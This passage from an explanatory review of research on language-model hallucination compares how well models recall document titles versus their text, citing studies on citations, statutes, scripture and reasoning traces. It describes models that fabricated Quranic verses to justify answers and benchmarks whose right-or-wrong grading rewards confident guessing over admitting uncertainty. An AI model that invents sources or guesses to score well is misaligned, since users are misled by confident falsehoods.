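*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal and colleagues, June 2026) studies a domain-adapted model, meaning one fine-tuned on specialist material. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. The library's documentation is real, but probably too new for the model to have seen it before fine-tuning.

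On test questions that closely resembled the training ones, 18% of the answers were wrong and another 38% were correct but included extra details. Porwal and colleagues count the extra details as harmless. Under a strict comparison with the source, some of these details would be content errors, though others may appear elsewhere in the documentation.

They then tested the model on 39 function names from the library in four stages, dropping a name as soon as the model failed on it. The model had to describe the function, name the right function for a task, pick the name out of a list that included similar invented names, and finally recognise that the function resembled one on another platform.

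| | Names that suggest the function | Names that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Functions tested | 23 | 16 |
| Described correctly | 20 | 3 |
| Named for a task | 9 | 0 |
| Picked from a list of similar names | 1 | 0 |
| Likeness recognised | 0 | 0 |

The first test is a form of cued recall that uses a function name instead of a title. The model passed it for 87% of names like "cancel_job" and 19% of names like "test_cache". Anyone could guess what "cancel_job" does, so a correct description is poor evidence of memory. The list of similar names was meant to catch such guessing, and the model picked the right name for only one of nine functions. Picking at random from five names would have got about two right.

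The numbers are small, and the reference descriptions may contain errors because a language model wrote them after reading the documentation. But the lesson applies to any cued test. A model can infer from a title like *A Crossing for Tarnbeck* that the article is about a crossing, so a grader who gives credit for the sentence "It crosses the River Ewle" may be rewarding a guess. Researchers who plant documents can avoid this by choosing titles that reveal nothing about the content, such as numbered diary entries.

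### Models that train on their own errors

Current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the well-scored ones more likely. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied how this affects recall. They used six open models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and OLMoE families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They first trained the models on the text of published stories and articles, which they treated as new to the models, and then on questions about those texts. The models reasoned in writing before answering, with no text to consult.

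The language model that checked that reasoning judged that between 44% and 55% of the sentences contained a claim the source text showed to be false. These rates can't be compared directly with *EpiK-Eval*'s, because here the sources were long and written in natural prose, the models were reasoning rather than reciting, and nobody asked for a title. But they suggest that the near-zero error rates on short templates don't extend to ordinary text, even in newer and larger models.

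The reward depended only on the final answer, so reasoning that contained a false statement could still earn a reward if the answer was correct. To test whether the models retained such statements, Atmakuru and Goyal turned them into multiple-choice questions and tested the models at intervals during training. For the stories and articles, the models' tendency to choose the false statement rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points after a reward. For false statements from questions outside the training set, it rose by only 0.5 points.

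After reinforcement learning, knowing the original text of a planted document is not enough to know what a model trained on, because the weights may also reflect the model's own faulty versions of the document. To separate those errors from imperfect memory of the original, a researcher has to test recall both before and after reinforcement learning.

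## Why do models keep a title and lose the text?

In the diary experiments, each title appeared in training about as often as the text under it. By contrast, the title of a well-known paper appears in thousands of reference lists, while its text may be on only a few websites. This difference in frequency is the most obvious reason a model would recall a title but get the text wrong.

There are three other possible explanations. The text is longer than the title, so it has more places for an error. The weights may hold the text, but the title alone may not be enough to retrieve it. Training may also have rewarded the model for guessing instead of leaving gaps. All four explanations could be true at once, but they have different remedies. For example, more training on a document helps if the weights don't hold its text, but may do little if the model only lacks the right cue.

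### Titles recur more often than texts

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) studied frequency and recall by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the database OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. Software compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of 8,913 references with real records. Matching details raised a reference's score and contradictions lowered it, and the title accounted for a quarter of the total weight. The researchers then multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic.

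For 16 models of known size, they fitted this curve:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Making the model ten times larger adds 1.48 to the sum in brackets, while having ten times as many works on the topic adds 0.46. A model therefore has to be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. Size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in quality.

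Smith and colleagues suggest that models keep a title and lose the text because a model stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the stored patterns overlap and interfere. Repetition strengthens a pattern, and a larger model has less interference. The data are consistent with this account but don't rule out others.

The researchers also fitted the curve to a simpler measure, whether the model gave the exact title of a real paper. This fit was almost equally good, explaining 60.4% of the variation instead of 59.9%, but its constants were different (2.08, 0.52 and −6.05). Putting three model sizes into both curves gives these predictions:

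| Model size | Climate change: title match | Climate change: composite score | Rural dropout: title match | Rural dropout: composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The two scores are nearly equal for the small model, but the title score is clearly higher for the largest one. We would expect this if, as models get larger, they learn real titles before the rest of the record. But the composite score also falls for irrelevant papers and contradictions, so the gap between the two scores isn't an error rate.

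A model can reproduce a real title but get the details wrong. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, produced nine references on political science, and eight of them cited the same real book, Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different publication years.

### Which details fail first

Citation counts measure how often individual papers are mentioned, rather than whole topics, since each citation puts the paper's title in another reference list. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 records by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 described papers that don't exist. The model named a real paper 83% of the time, but 82% of those records contained an error.

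The records were more accurate for papers with more citations, and accuracy levelled off close to perfect at around 1,000 citations. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) reanalysed the same 100 records, so it isn't independent evidence. It puts the midpoint of the improvement at about 90 citations. The least-cited paper in the near-perfect group had 1,248 citations.

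Near-perfect records start to appear at around 1,000 citations, but errors also occur for papers with many more. GPT-4.1 correctly gave the title of the paper by Lewis and colleagues on retrieval-augmented generation (12,218 citations), but dated it 2023 instead of 2020 and placed it in a journal instead of a conference, with a false volume and page numbers. For a topic with several famous papers by the same lead author, the model combined their details under a title that none of them has. The closest real paper had 19,612 citations. Frequency evidently helps less when two well-known documents resemble each other, as the articles on the Tarnbeck and Colby bridges do.

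Among the 68 partly wrong records, the title and first author became more accurate at fairly low citation counts. The co-authors and journal were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations, and the volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi's explanation is that web pages often mention a paper's title and first author, but usually only reference lists give the rest.

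The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citations, which Niimi interprets as the model guessing a plausible year for the topic. A simpler explanation may be the prompt, which specified "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. The four records that Niimi presents as representative errors are all dated 2023.

These studies measured recall of bibliographic details and didn't test the text of the papers. A model could get every reference right without knowing what any of the papers contain, so the evidence here is indirect. If models get co-authors wrong more often than titles because fewer pages mention the co-authors, they should also get a paragraph from the middle of a paper wrong, since even fewer pages reproduce it.

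There is some direct evidence that frequency matters for body text. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) reports that older models reproduced more verbatim text from popular books than from less popular ones. But popular books have both well-known titles and widely copied texts, so this result can't show what happens when only the title is common.

### Recalling a paper's content from its title

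Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, did test content, but only its gist. They wanted to find out whether models could come up with the ideas in future papers, so they had to exclude papers the models could already recall. They gave Claude Opus 5 the titles of 849 machine-learning papers, without any subtitle after a colon, and asked for each paper's research problem, method and findings. GPT-5.6 Terra then scored, from 0 to 100, how closely each answer agreed in meaning with a summary of the real paper.

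The average score fell from 87.9 for papers from November 2025 to 52.6 for papers from December, near the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data end. Titles are unlikely to have become much less informative in a month, so the high scores before the drop probably came from memory rather than guesses based on the title.

These results make a general threshold of 1,000 citations look doubtful. Papers from November 2025 had little time to collect citations before the training data ended, yet Opus 5 could describe them well. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is imperfect because Opus 5 is much newer and many websites may have discussed these papers, which had topped a popular daily list. Still, recalling the gist of a paper probably takes less repetition than recalling its exact details.

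A high score here doesn't rule out many content errors. The judge allowed differences in wording and level of detail, so an answer could describe the right method but give the wrong dataset or percentage and still score well. That answer would count as a hallucination under the strict definition of a content error.

### Statutes and scripture

Laws allow a stricter test, because the section number serves as the title and a grader can compare the recited text with the official wording. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) reports an early test of this kind, in which GPT-3 had to recite 530 sections of US federal law from their numbers. The researchers compared each recitation with every section in the same part of the code. The requested section was the closest match in only eight cases, or 1.5%. On average, it ranked near the middle of the list, about where it would be if the number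 had no effect on the recitation.

Many of these recitations gave the gist of a different section. GPT-3 had apparently learned a lot of legal text without learning which number belonged to which section. A descriptive title such as *A Crossing for Tarnbeck* gives the model some idea of the content, but a section number gives it almost none and looks much like neighboring numbers.

*CLaw* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten more recent models on Chinese national statutes. The models had to recite provisions from their numbers and identify the numbers of provisions from their text. Doubao-1.5-Pro was the best at identifying numbers, and it named the right article 58.8% of the time. Courts often cite a particular paragraph within an article, and the models' average accuracy was only about a third as high when they had to name the paragraph too.

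When reciting provisions, the models inserted text from other articles, made small changes that altered the legal meaning, and invented provisions. They also recited repealed provisions, an error unrelated to how well the model learned the text. An amendment changes the wording of an article but often leaves its number the same, so the training data may contain several texts under one title, and the old one may be more common. A grader therefore has to specify which version of a law is the target, because a perfect recitation of last year's version could otherwise count as either correct or wrong.

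Models also differ in how accurately they recite laws that are all frequently cited. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on reciting 200 German provisions from their identifiers alone. Half of the provisions were common in reference solutions to practice law exams, and the other half in court decisions. Models that recited the exam provisions more accurately also wrote better exam essays, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This suggests that accurate recitation depends on a model's general strength or its training on German law, as well as on how often a provision appears.

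Scripture should be easier, because verses have standard numbers and the web contains many copies. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) includes 1,066 multiple-choice questions that give the number of a Quran verse and ask for its text. The options include the verse with the most similar wording, a verse two places away, and a statement that no such verse exists, which is correct when the number is higher than the chapter's verse count. These options cover the likely confusions well, but choosing a text from a list is easier than reciting it.

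*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) cites earlier research which found that some models, particularly open-source ones, fabricated Quranic verses to justify their answers. Those models were answering questions, not reciting a verse they had been given by number, so this is closer to inventing a document than to getting a known one wrong. Still, it shows that a model can produce false scripture even though the true text is very common.

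### More text, more chances for error

Even if a model reproduced the title and each sentence of the text equally accurately, the text as a whole would be wrong more often than the title. The table assumes that each sentence has an independent 2% chance of error.

| Sentences | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 87% |

If a model had an independent 2% chance of getting the title and each sentence wrong, a 20-sentence document would be about 17 times as likely to contain an error as its title. To bring the document's chance of error down to 2%, the model would have to get each sentence wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

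Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A 20-sentence document with a 2% error rate per sentence has 0.4 wrong sentences on average. If wrong sentences always came in groups of four, only one document in ten would contain any, compared with one in three if errors were independent. Length would still matter, but less than the table suggests.

The diary study found no effect of length, but its entries were short and almost free of errors. A longer text only gives a model more sentences to get wrong, so something else has to explain why it gets any of them wrong.

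Xu and colleagues found that models recited undivided articles of law significantly better than articles with paragraphs or subparagraphs. Length may be part of the reason, but divided articles also have more complicated numbering, which makes the right passage harder to find.

A grader could learn more by recording the error rate at each sentence position. If errors accumulate only because the text gets longer, the 20th sentence should be wrong as often as the first. If later sentences are wrong more often, the model may be building on its own mistakes, or the later parts of documents may be less common in the training data. Correcting each sentence before the model continues would help separate these explanations, because it should reduce later errors only if the model was building on its mistakes.

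### Stored but out of reach

A model can also fail to produce something that its weights contain. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model never stored (the empty shelves) from facts that it stored but can't recall when asked (the lost keys). They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club).

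To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original text, cut off just before the part of the fact being tested. The model had to either continue the text or answer a question added at the end. They generated eight responses to each version and counted the fact as stored if more than half of the graded responses to either version were correct. They then removed the text and asked four ordinary questions. For example, two asked, in different words, where Oasis first played, and two asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. They counted the fact as known only if the model passed all four.

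The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when they answered without first writing out their reasoning, and 11–12% when they wrote it out.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests for storage but all four tests for knowledge. But some of the gap remains under a more even comparison that uses the direct questions alone, where GPT-5 knew only 82.9% of the facts it had stored.

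These results also change what frequency seems to do. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference between popular and rare facts was much larger in recall than in storage:

| | Facts from popular pages | Facts from rarely visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Repetition may therefore help a strong model mainly by making stored facts easier to recall. Small models often lacked the fact entirely. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

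Calderon and colleagues tested single facts, not documents, but their storage test closely resembles reciting a document from the middle. The model received about 100 words of the original text, a much stronger cue than a title. A model asked for *A Crossing for Tarnbeck* has only the title at first, so if it gets the opening sentence wrong, it may be unable to recall the rest of the true text even though the weights hold it.

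A recall test could check whether the model stored a document's text by asking for the document twice, once with only the title and once with the title and the true first sentence. If the errors in the remaining sentences mostly disappear in the second version, the model had probably stored the text. The first sentence could also help it guess, so the grader should run the same comparison on similar documents that the model can't have seen.

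### How much one token can recover

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller cue in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They asked 16 open models factual questions and started each model's answer with the first token of the correct one. When the correct answer was two or more tokens long, this corrected 40–50% of each model's errors, except in the three weakest models, where it corrected at least a fifth. Starting with a random token made the answers less accurate.

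Sok and colleagues tested whether the token simply gives the answer away. Someone who hears that the 1900 Olympic city starts with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. They paired questions whose answers were of the same type and gave each question both its own correct first token and its partner's. They also matched the two tokens by the probability the model had assigned them beforehand. If the tokens only supplied a hint, the model should have been equally confident after either one.

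In this test, four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where chance would be 50%. That is clear evidence of some stored knowledge, but hints could easily explain part of the improvement. The models could rarely find the correct start without help, because they were usually even more confident in their own wrong one.

A model has to start many factual claims correctly in a document, but only one in a short answer. In the Tarnbeck article, the token after "designed by" may determine whether the model writes Maud Hessle or Piers Aldous, and the token after "14 May" determines the year. The title helps the model begin the right article, but it may not help much with recalling a name in the third sentence. Sok and colleagues suggest testing the first token of each factual claim in longer texts, which would show whether content errors begin there.

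### Why a model guesses instead of leaving a gap

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives two reasons, one from each stage of training, why the model writes a false sentence when it could stop or say that it doesn't remember. Neither missing text nor a weak cue explains this.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. This is because the number of facts seen only once indicates how many others the model has never seen, just as finding many species only once suggests that many more remain undiscovered. For an unseen birthday, a model whose probabilities match its data will give some probability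 to plausible but false dates instead of putting it all on "I don't know".

The theorem is about isolated facts, but the details of a document are often isolated facts too. A reader can't infer the opening date of a footbridge or the name of its designer from anything else. If only the article about Tarnbeck gives these details, each appears once, while the article's title may also appear in menus, links and search listings.

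The second stage of training should teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who optimise for these scores end up with models that guess.

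The proposed remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to set a matching penalty. With a threshold of *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving the right opening year for the footbridge. Under right-or-wrong grading, writing a year earns 0.3 points on average and leaving it out earns nothing. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong year loses 9 points, so writing one has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9, or −6.

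This incentive probably affects the text more than the title. A user who supplies a title and asks for the full article indicates that the text exists, and a response with gaps looks like a failure to follow the request. The model's confidence can be high for the title and low for half the details in the text. Unless the grader penalises false details more than missing ones, the model scores best by writing a complete article and guessing where necessary.

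It also matters whether the confidence threshold applies to the whole document or to each sentence. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each sentence of a five-sentence document right, independently. It will get all five right only about 33% of the time. With a 50% threshold, the model should decline to recite the document if the threshold applies to the whole, but should write all five sentences if it applies to each one.

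Published results fit this explanation, though none isolates it. Niimi instructed GPT-4.1 to leave any uncertain field blank, but most of its records still contained false details. In the test by Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 often declined to answer, and it finished last in identifying provisions because the accuracy score gave no credit for declining. Xu and colleagues plan to report abstentions separately.

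The title-only test by Wen and colleagues also suggests that models may be guessing. On 87 papers that no model appeared to have memorised, Claude Opus 5 and two other models averaged between 23 and 27 points out of 100 from the title alone. GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.5, but the scores don't show whether it declined more often or guessed worse. A model that answers "I don't know this paper" would presumably score close to zero, so this kind of grading also favours guessing.

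A researcher could measure the effect on recalled documents by requesting the same titles under two sets of instructions. One set would ask for the complete text. The other would state a penalty for errors and tell the model to leave out any detail it is less than 90% sure of. Content errors that became omissions under the second set would be guesses the model could have withheld. The remaining errors would be harder to fix, because the model would have stated them with confidence despite the penalty.

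## Can the final answer be right when the recalled document is wrong?

A model that fills the gaps in a recalled document with guesses can still answer a question about it correctly, because most questions depend on only a sentence or two of the document. Current models often write out what they recall before they answer, so a grader can score the recalled text and the answer separately and count how often the scores differ.

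### Four combinations of recall and answer

Suppose a grader asks a model to recite *A Crossing for Tarnbeck* and then say how old the footbridge was when the flood struck. The bridge opened in 1931 and the flood came in 1968, so the right answer is 37 years.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right text** | The model recites the article correctly and answers 37. | The model recites the article correctly and answers 47. |
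| **Wrong text** | The model names Piers Aldous as the designer, gets both dates right and answers 37. | The model gives 1937 as the opening year and answers 31. |

When the recalled text is right but the answer is wrong, the error happened after recall. The model may have subtracted badly or misread the question. It may also have worked out 37 and then given a different number, which the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls "think–answer mismatch". The three-stage breakdown in *EpiK-Eval* covers only the top row, because it scored the later steps only when recall was correct.

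There are several ways a model can answer correctly after recalling a document wrongly. In the table, the model correctly recalled the sentences that the question depends on and made its error elsewhere.

The model may also know the answer independently of what it wrote. It could leave the flood out of the recited article and still give the year when asked. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering let models recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–15% of the facts they hadn't stored. So a fact missing from one attempt at recall can still be in the weights.

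If the question has few possible answers, the model can guess correctly. A guess about whether the bridge was more than 35 years old when the flood struck would be right about half the time. Errors can also cancel out. If the model dates the opening to 1937 and the flood to 1974, both years are wrong, but the difference is still the correct 37 years.

A grader can test whether the model used its own text by editing that text before the model answers. Suppose the grader changes the year of the flood from 1968 to 1978. If the answer changes from 37 to 47, the model took the date from the text. If it stays at 37, the date probably came from the weights.

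### Reciting before answering

In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared recitations with answers, before models routinely reasoned at length. They used a few worked examples to prompt a model to write a relevant passage from memory, then answer with that passage in its prompt.

Training texts rarely state facts in the way people ask for them, and the method relies on this. A textbook is unlikely to contain "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but it may well print the digits in order. A student who has memorised the digits can recite them and count to the tenth.

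The method recites 20 passages, answers from each and takes the most common answer, which limits the effect of any single bad passage. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, from 31.5% to 35.8%. Codex scored 49.3% when it received the true passage instead.

In one version of the method, Sun and colleagues trained Google's PaLM to write a label before each passage, consisting of the article title, section headings and paragraph number. They sampled the labels at random for variety, but had the model choose the most likely next word when writing each passage, to keep the facts accurate. This raised PaLM's accuracy on Natural Questions from 28.7% to 32.2%. Answer accuracy doesn't show how often the model wrote the right passage for a label.

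Sun and colleagues also checked individual recitations on 1,024 trivia questions, using Google's UL2 and Meta's OPT-30B:

| Passage contains the answer | Final answer | UL2 | OPT-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | 33.6% | 30.1% |
| Yes | Wrong | 7.9% | 9.8% |
| No | Right | 12.1% | 12.6% |
| No | Wrong | 46.4% | 47.6% |

When the passage contained the answer, UL2 answered correctly 81% of the time and OPT-30B 75%. When it didn't, both were right about 21% of the time. More than a quarter of each model's right answers followed a passage that didn't contain the answer.

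However, Sun and colleagues counted a recitation as correct if it contained the words of the answer. By this rule, a Tarnbeck article with the wrong opening year, the wrong designer and an invented plaque is correct for a question about the year of the flood, as long as it gives that year. The 30–34% of cases with a "correct" passage and a right answer must therefore include some faulty passages, and nobody knows how many. The rule can also mark an accurate passage as incorrect because it is about something else. The table therefore shows how often the answer appeared in the text, not how often the text was accurate.

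### False sentences behind right answers

Checking every sentence reveals many more errors. Atmakuru and Goyal found that when models answered questions about stories correctly, up to 55% of the sentences in their reasoning were false. The prompt included each story's title and author along with the question.

The researchers ran the same check on general trivia questions, where false sentences made up 27–46% of the reasoning. The models wrote an average of 9 to 13 sentences per question, so a typical right answer came with three to five false sentences.

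These rates are probably higher than they would be in a random sample of right answers. The researchers took 200 pieces of reasoning per model from a pool that had already yielded a false statement for a later test. They had also dropped questions the model answered correctly on every attempt, presumably the easiest ones. The questions about stories were multiple choice, so some right answers must have been guesses. Guessing is less likely to explain the right answers to the trivia questions, which offered no options.

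A model that continues a story well from an excerpt may still misremember it while reasoning, so weak storage of the text doesn't fully explain the errors either. After training on the stories but before training on the questions, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-14B continued stories about equally well, scoring 0.66 and 0.65 on ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in pairs of adjacent words. Yet 54% of Olmo's reasoning sentences were false, compared with 44% of Qwen's.

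### Do false facts lead to wrong answers?

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested whether errors in the reasoning carry over to the answer. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 1,000 factual questions from each of two collections, closed-book, 100 times per question. A language model extracted the facts stated in each reasoning trace (the text written before the answer), leaving out any that gave the answer away. Another model then checked each fact with a web search.

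| Facts in the reasoning | Right answers, SimpleQA Verified | Right answers, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The model was right much less often after stating a false fact, though a quarter to a third of these attempts still ended in a correct answer. Part of the difference must come from the questions. If a model knows little about an obscure author, it will probably make false statements about the author and get the answer wrong, even if neither error causes the other.

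To control for difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, using questions with at least 10 error-free reasoning traces and at least 10 faulty ones. For each question, they plotted the share of right answers after error-free reasoning against the share after faulty reasoning, then fitted a line. If false facts made no difference and the shares were exact, the slope would be 1. It was 0.84 for one collection and 0.86 for the other.

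But chance variation also flattens such a line. If false facts had no effect and the true shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, estimating each share from 10 error-free traces would give a slope of about 0.83, and estimating it from 50 would give about 0.96. Many questions probably had far more than 10 such traces, so the slopes are evidence of an effect, but they don't reliably show its size.

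A simulation of selecting among the traces gives a better idea. For each question, the researchers calculated how often the model would be right if it used only traces that met a certain condition:

| Traces used | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Requiring the facts to be correct added 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points to the accuracy of traces that stated facts. The gap between error-free and faulty reasoning on the same question must be larger than this, because the middle row already includes many error-free traces. But it is probably much smaller than the 15- and 39-point differences in the pooled results.

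Even this comparison doesn't prove that a false fact causes a wrong answer, because an attempt that happens to start well may produce both correct facts and a correct answer. Inserting a false fact into otherwise identical reasoning would test this more directly.

Selecting traces this way also has limited practical use, because a system that can search the web to check every intermediate fact could search for the answer directly. In *Thinking to recall*, a blog post about the research, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) suggest using such checks during training instead, to reward reasoning whose intermediate facts are correct. The finished model would then not need to search.

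### Naming the source and getting the answer

A related test compares answers with titles. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) gave models a short description of an economic setting, a cause such as a rise in the minimum wage, and an outcome such as employment. The models had to predict whether the original study reported a positive, negative or mixed effect, or no significant effect.

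For 68 of these items, each from a different paper, the researchers also asked 19 models to identify the paper without searching. On average, proprietary models correctly named the title, an author and the journal 22.7% of the time, and open models did so 0.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the rest, at 77.9%.

Identifying a paper was not consistently correlated with predicting its result correctly. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation was 0.012, where 0 means no relationship. Among the 13 models that identified at least one paper, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.14, and none was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

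With only 68 items, the researchers could easily have missed a modest link. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro runs from about −0.23 to 0.25. They also tested whether models did better on results from highly cited papers and found no significant association across 1,804 items. Niimi, by contrast, found that GPT-4.1 gave more accurate bibliographic records for papers with more citations.

Naming the paper may not help because the model may recall the title but not the finding, which is the error a content score is designed to catch. The model may also be able to answer correctly without the paper, because general knowledge of economics is often enough to predict the direction of an effect. Word patterns alone also help somewhat, since a basic statistical classifier that used only the words in the item reached about 47% accuracy, compared with an average of 68–69% for the language models.

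Conversely, a model that can't name a paper may still have retained its findings, as Lee and colleagues point out. A grader could separate these cases by giving the model each paper's title, asking for the paper's main result, and comparing the score on that question with both the title score and the answer.

### What a single question misses

Answer accuracy can be high even when many recalled documents contain errors. In the earlier example, 60 correctly titled documents have five sentences each, and 15 of the documents have one wrong sentence. Suppose the grader asks one question about a randomly chosen sentence from each document, and the model answers from the text it recalled.

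Each faulty document has a one-in-five chance of producing a wrong answer, so the grader should expect three wrong answers out of 60. Answer accuracy would be 95%, even though the content hallucination rate is 25%. If the grader asks two questions per document, each about a different sentence, they should expect to find six of the 15 faulty documents. To find all 15, the grader would have to ask about every sentence, which is almost the same as scoring the content.

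Even then, the questions would miss invented additions. The grader writes questions from the true article, which doesn't mention a brass plaque, so none of them will cover one. But a user who reads the recalled article will see the plaque and have no reason to doubt it if the rest has proved accurate.

Wrong answers are also ambiguous because, as Calderon and colleagues point out, the model may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it. A content score shows where in the document the recall went wrong, so the grader can test that passage again with a stronger cue.

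### When training rewards false recall

A right answer that follows a false text can also affect later versions of the model. If a developer rewards only the final answer, training also reinforces everything the model wrote before it. A model that recited the faulty Tarnbeck article and correctly dated the flood to 1968 would become more likely to repeat the details about Piers Aldous and the plaque, along with the right year.

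The rise that Atmakuru and Goyal measured in their multiple-choice test on the stories also appeared with the trivia questions, where models chose the false statement 4.0 percentage points more often after a reward. They did not choose false statements more often when those came from questions outside the training set.

The effect seems to depend on the reward. When the researchers repeated the test with false statements from reasoning that led to a wrong answer, the models became no more likely to choose them on average, and about 2 points less likely for trivia. The effect was also stronger for hard questions. The training method compares several attempts at the same question, so when only one or two succeed, each gets a larger boost, as do any false statements in it.

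Statements that the model withdrew before answering gained 3.8 points on average, almost the same as the 3.9 gained by statements it did not withdraw. In one example of a withdrawn statement from the paper, a model places Mount Everest in Arizona, corrects itself and then gives the right answer.

The models also became less likely to reject the false statements. When "None of the above" was the correct option, they picked it 7.2 points less often after the reward. The false statements generally persisted through a second round of training on the same questions. A common safeguard, which penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point, reduced the effect on the stories by only about half a point.

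The size of the effect on ordinary use is uncertain, since choosing a statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. In the questions about stories, the other options were usually false as well, so the test mostly measured a preference for one falsehood over others. The trivia questions provide some stronger evidence. In a sample of 200, 39 included the truth among the options. Before a round of training, the models chose the true option in 27 of these 39 questions and the rewarded falsehood in 8. Afterward, they chose the true option in 15 and the rewarded falsehood in 14. The researchers also found that the models assigned a higher probability to writing the false statements when given no options.

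### Does the text have to be accurate if the answer is?

One could object that errors in the recalled document don't matter when the text is only a means to an answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) argues that the right reasoning for recall is whatever elicits the memory, so it need not be logical or even readable to people. On this view, a false sentence is useful if it helps a model find the right date.

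An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues supports the objection. They replaced Gemini's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 20.6% without any reasoning, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%. These results are close to the 27.9% and 56.9% the model scored with its real reasoning on slightly smaller sets of questions. Much of the benefit for a single answer therefore came from the extra computation of writing more text, whatever the text said.

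The content did matter when the researchers counted the questions the model could answer correctly at least once in many attempts. Meaningless text never fully matched real reasoning on that measure, and a list of relevant facts helped more than filler of the same length. For example, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning but succeeded after listing the kings in order. A wrong date for the third king in such a list would be harmless, but leaving out one of the first ten kings could lead the model to name the eleventh instead.

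Atmakuru and Goyal note that penalising every false statement might also discourage a model from considering possible answers and rejecting the wrong ones, which is part of what makes reasoning effective.

The objection is reasonable for text that nobody reads and nothing reuses. It doesn't apply when the user asked for the document itself, because then the text is the answer, and a false contract clause makes it wrong. It also doesn't apply when a user reads the recalled text to check the answer. Someone who sees the right year for the flood next to the name Piers Aldous may believe both.

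Software can also reuse the text. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that reasoning errors can spread into later decisions and memory. If an assistant answered the question about the flood and then saved its faulty Tarnbeck article as a note, it might consult the note a week later and name the wrong designer, even if it read the note correctly.

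The objection is weakest when a developer trains on a model's full reasoning, which no user saw. A grader who scores only the finished document can ignore a false sentence that the model withdrew while reasoning, but the developer can't, because the models retained withdrawn statements almost as strongly as the rest.

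## Does the same error appear when models look up and cite sources?

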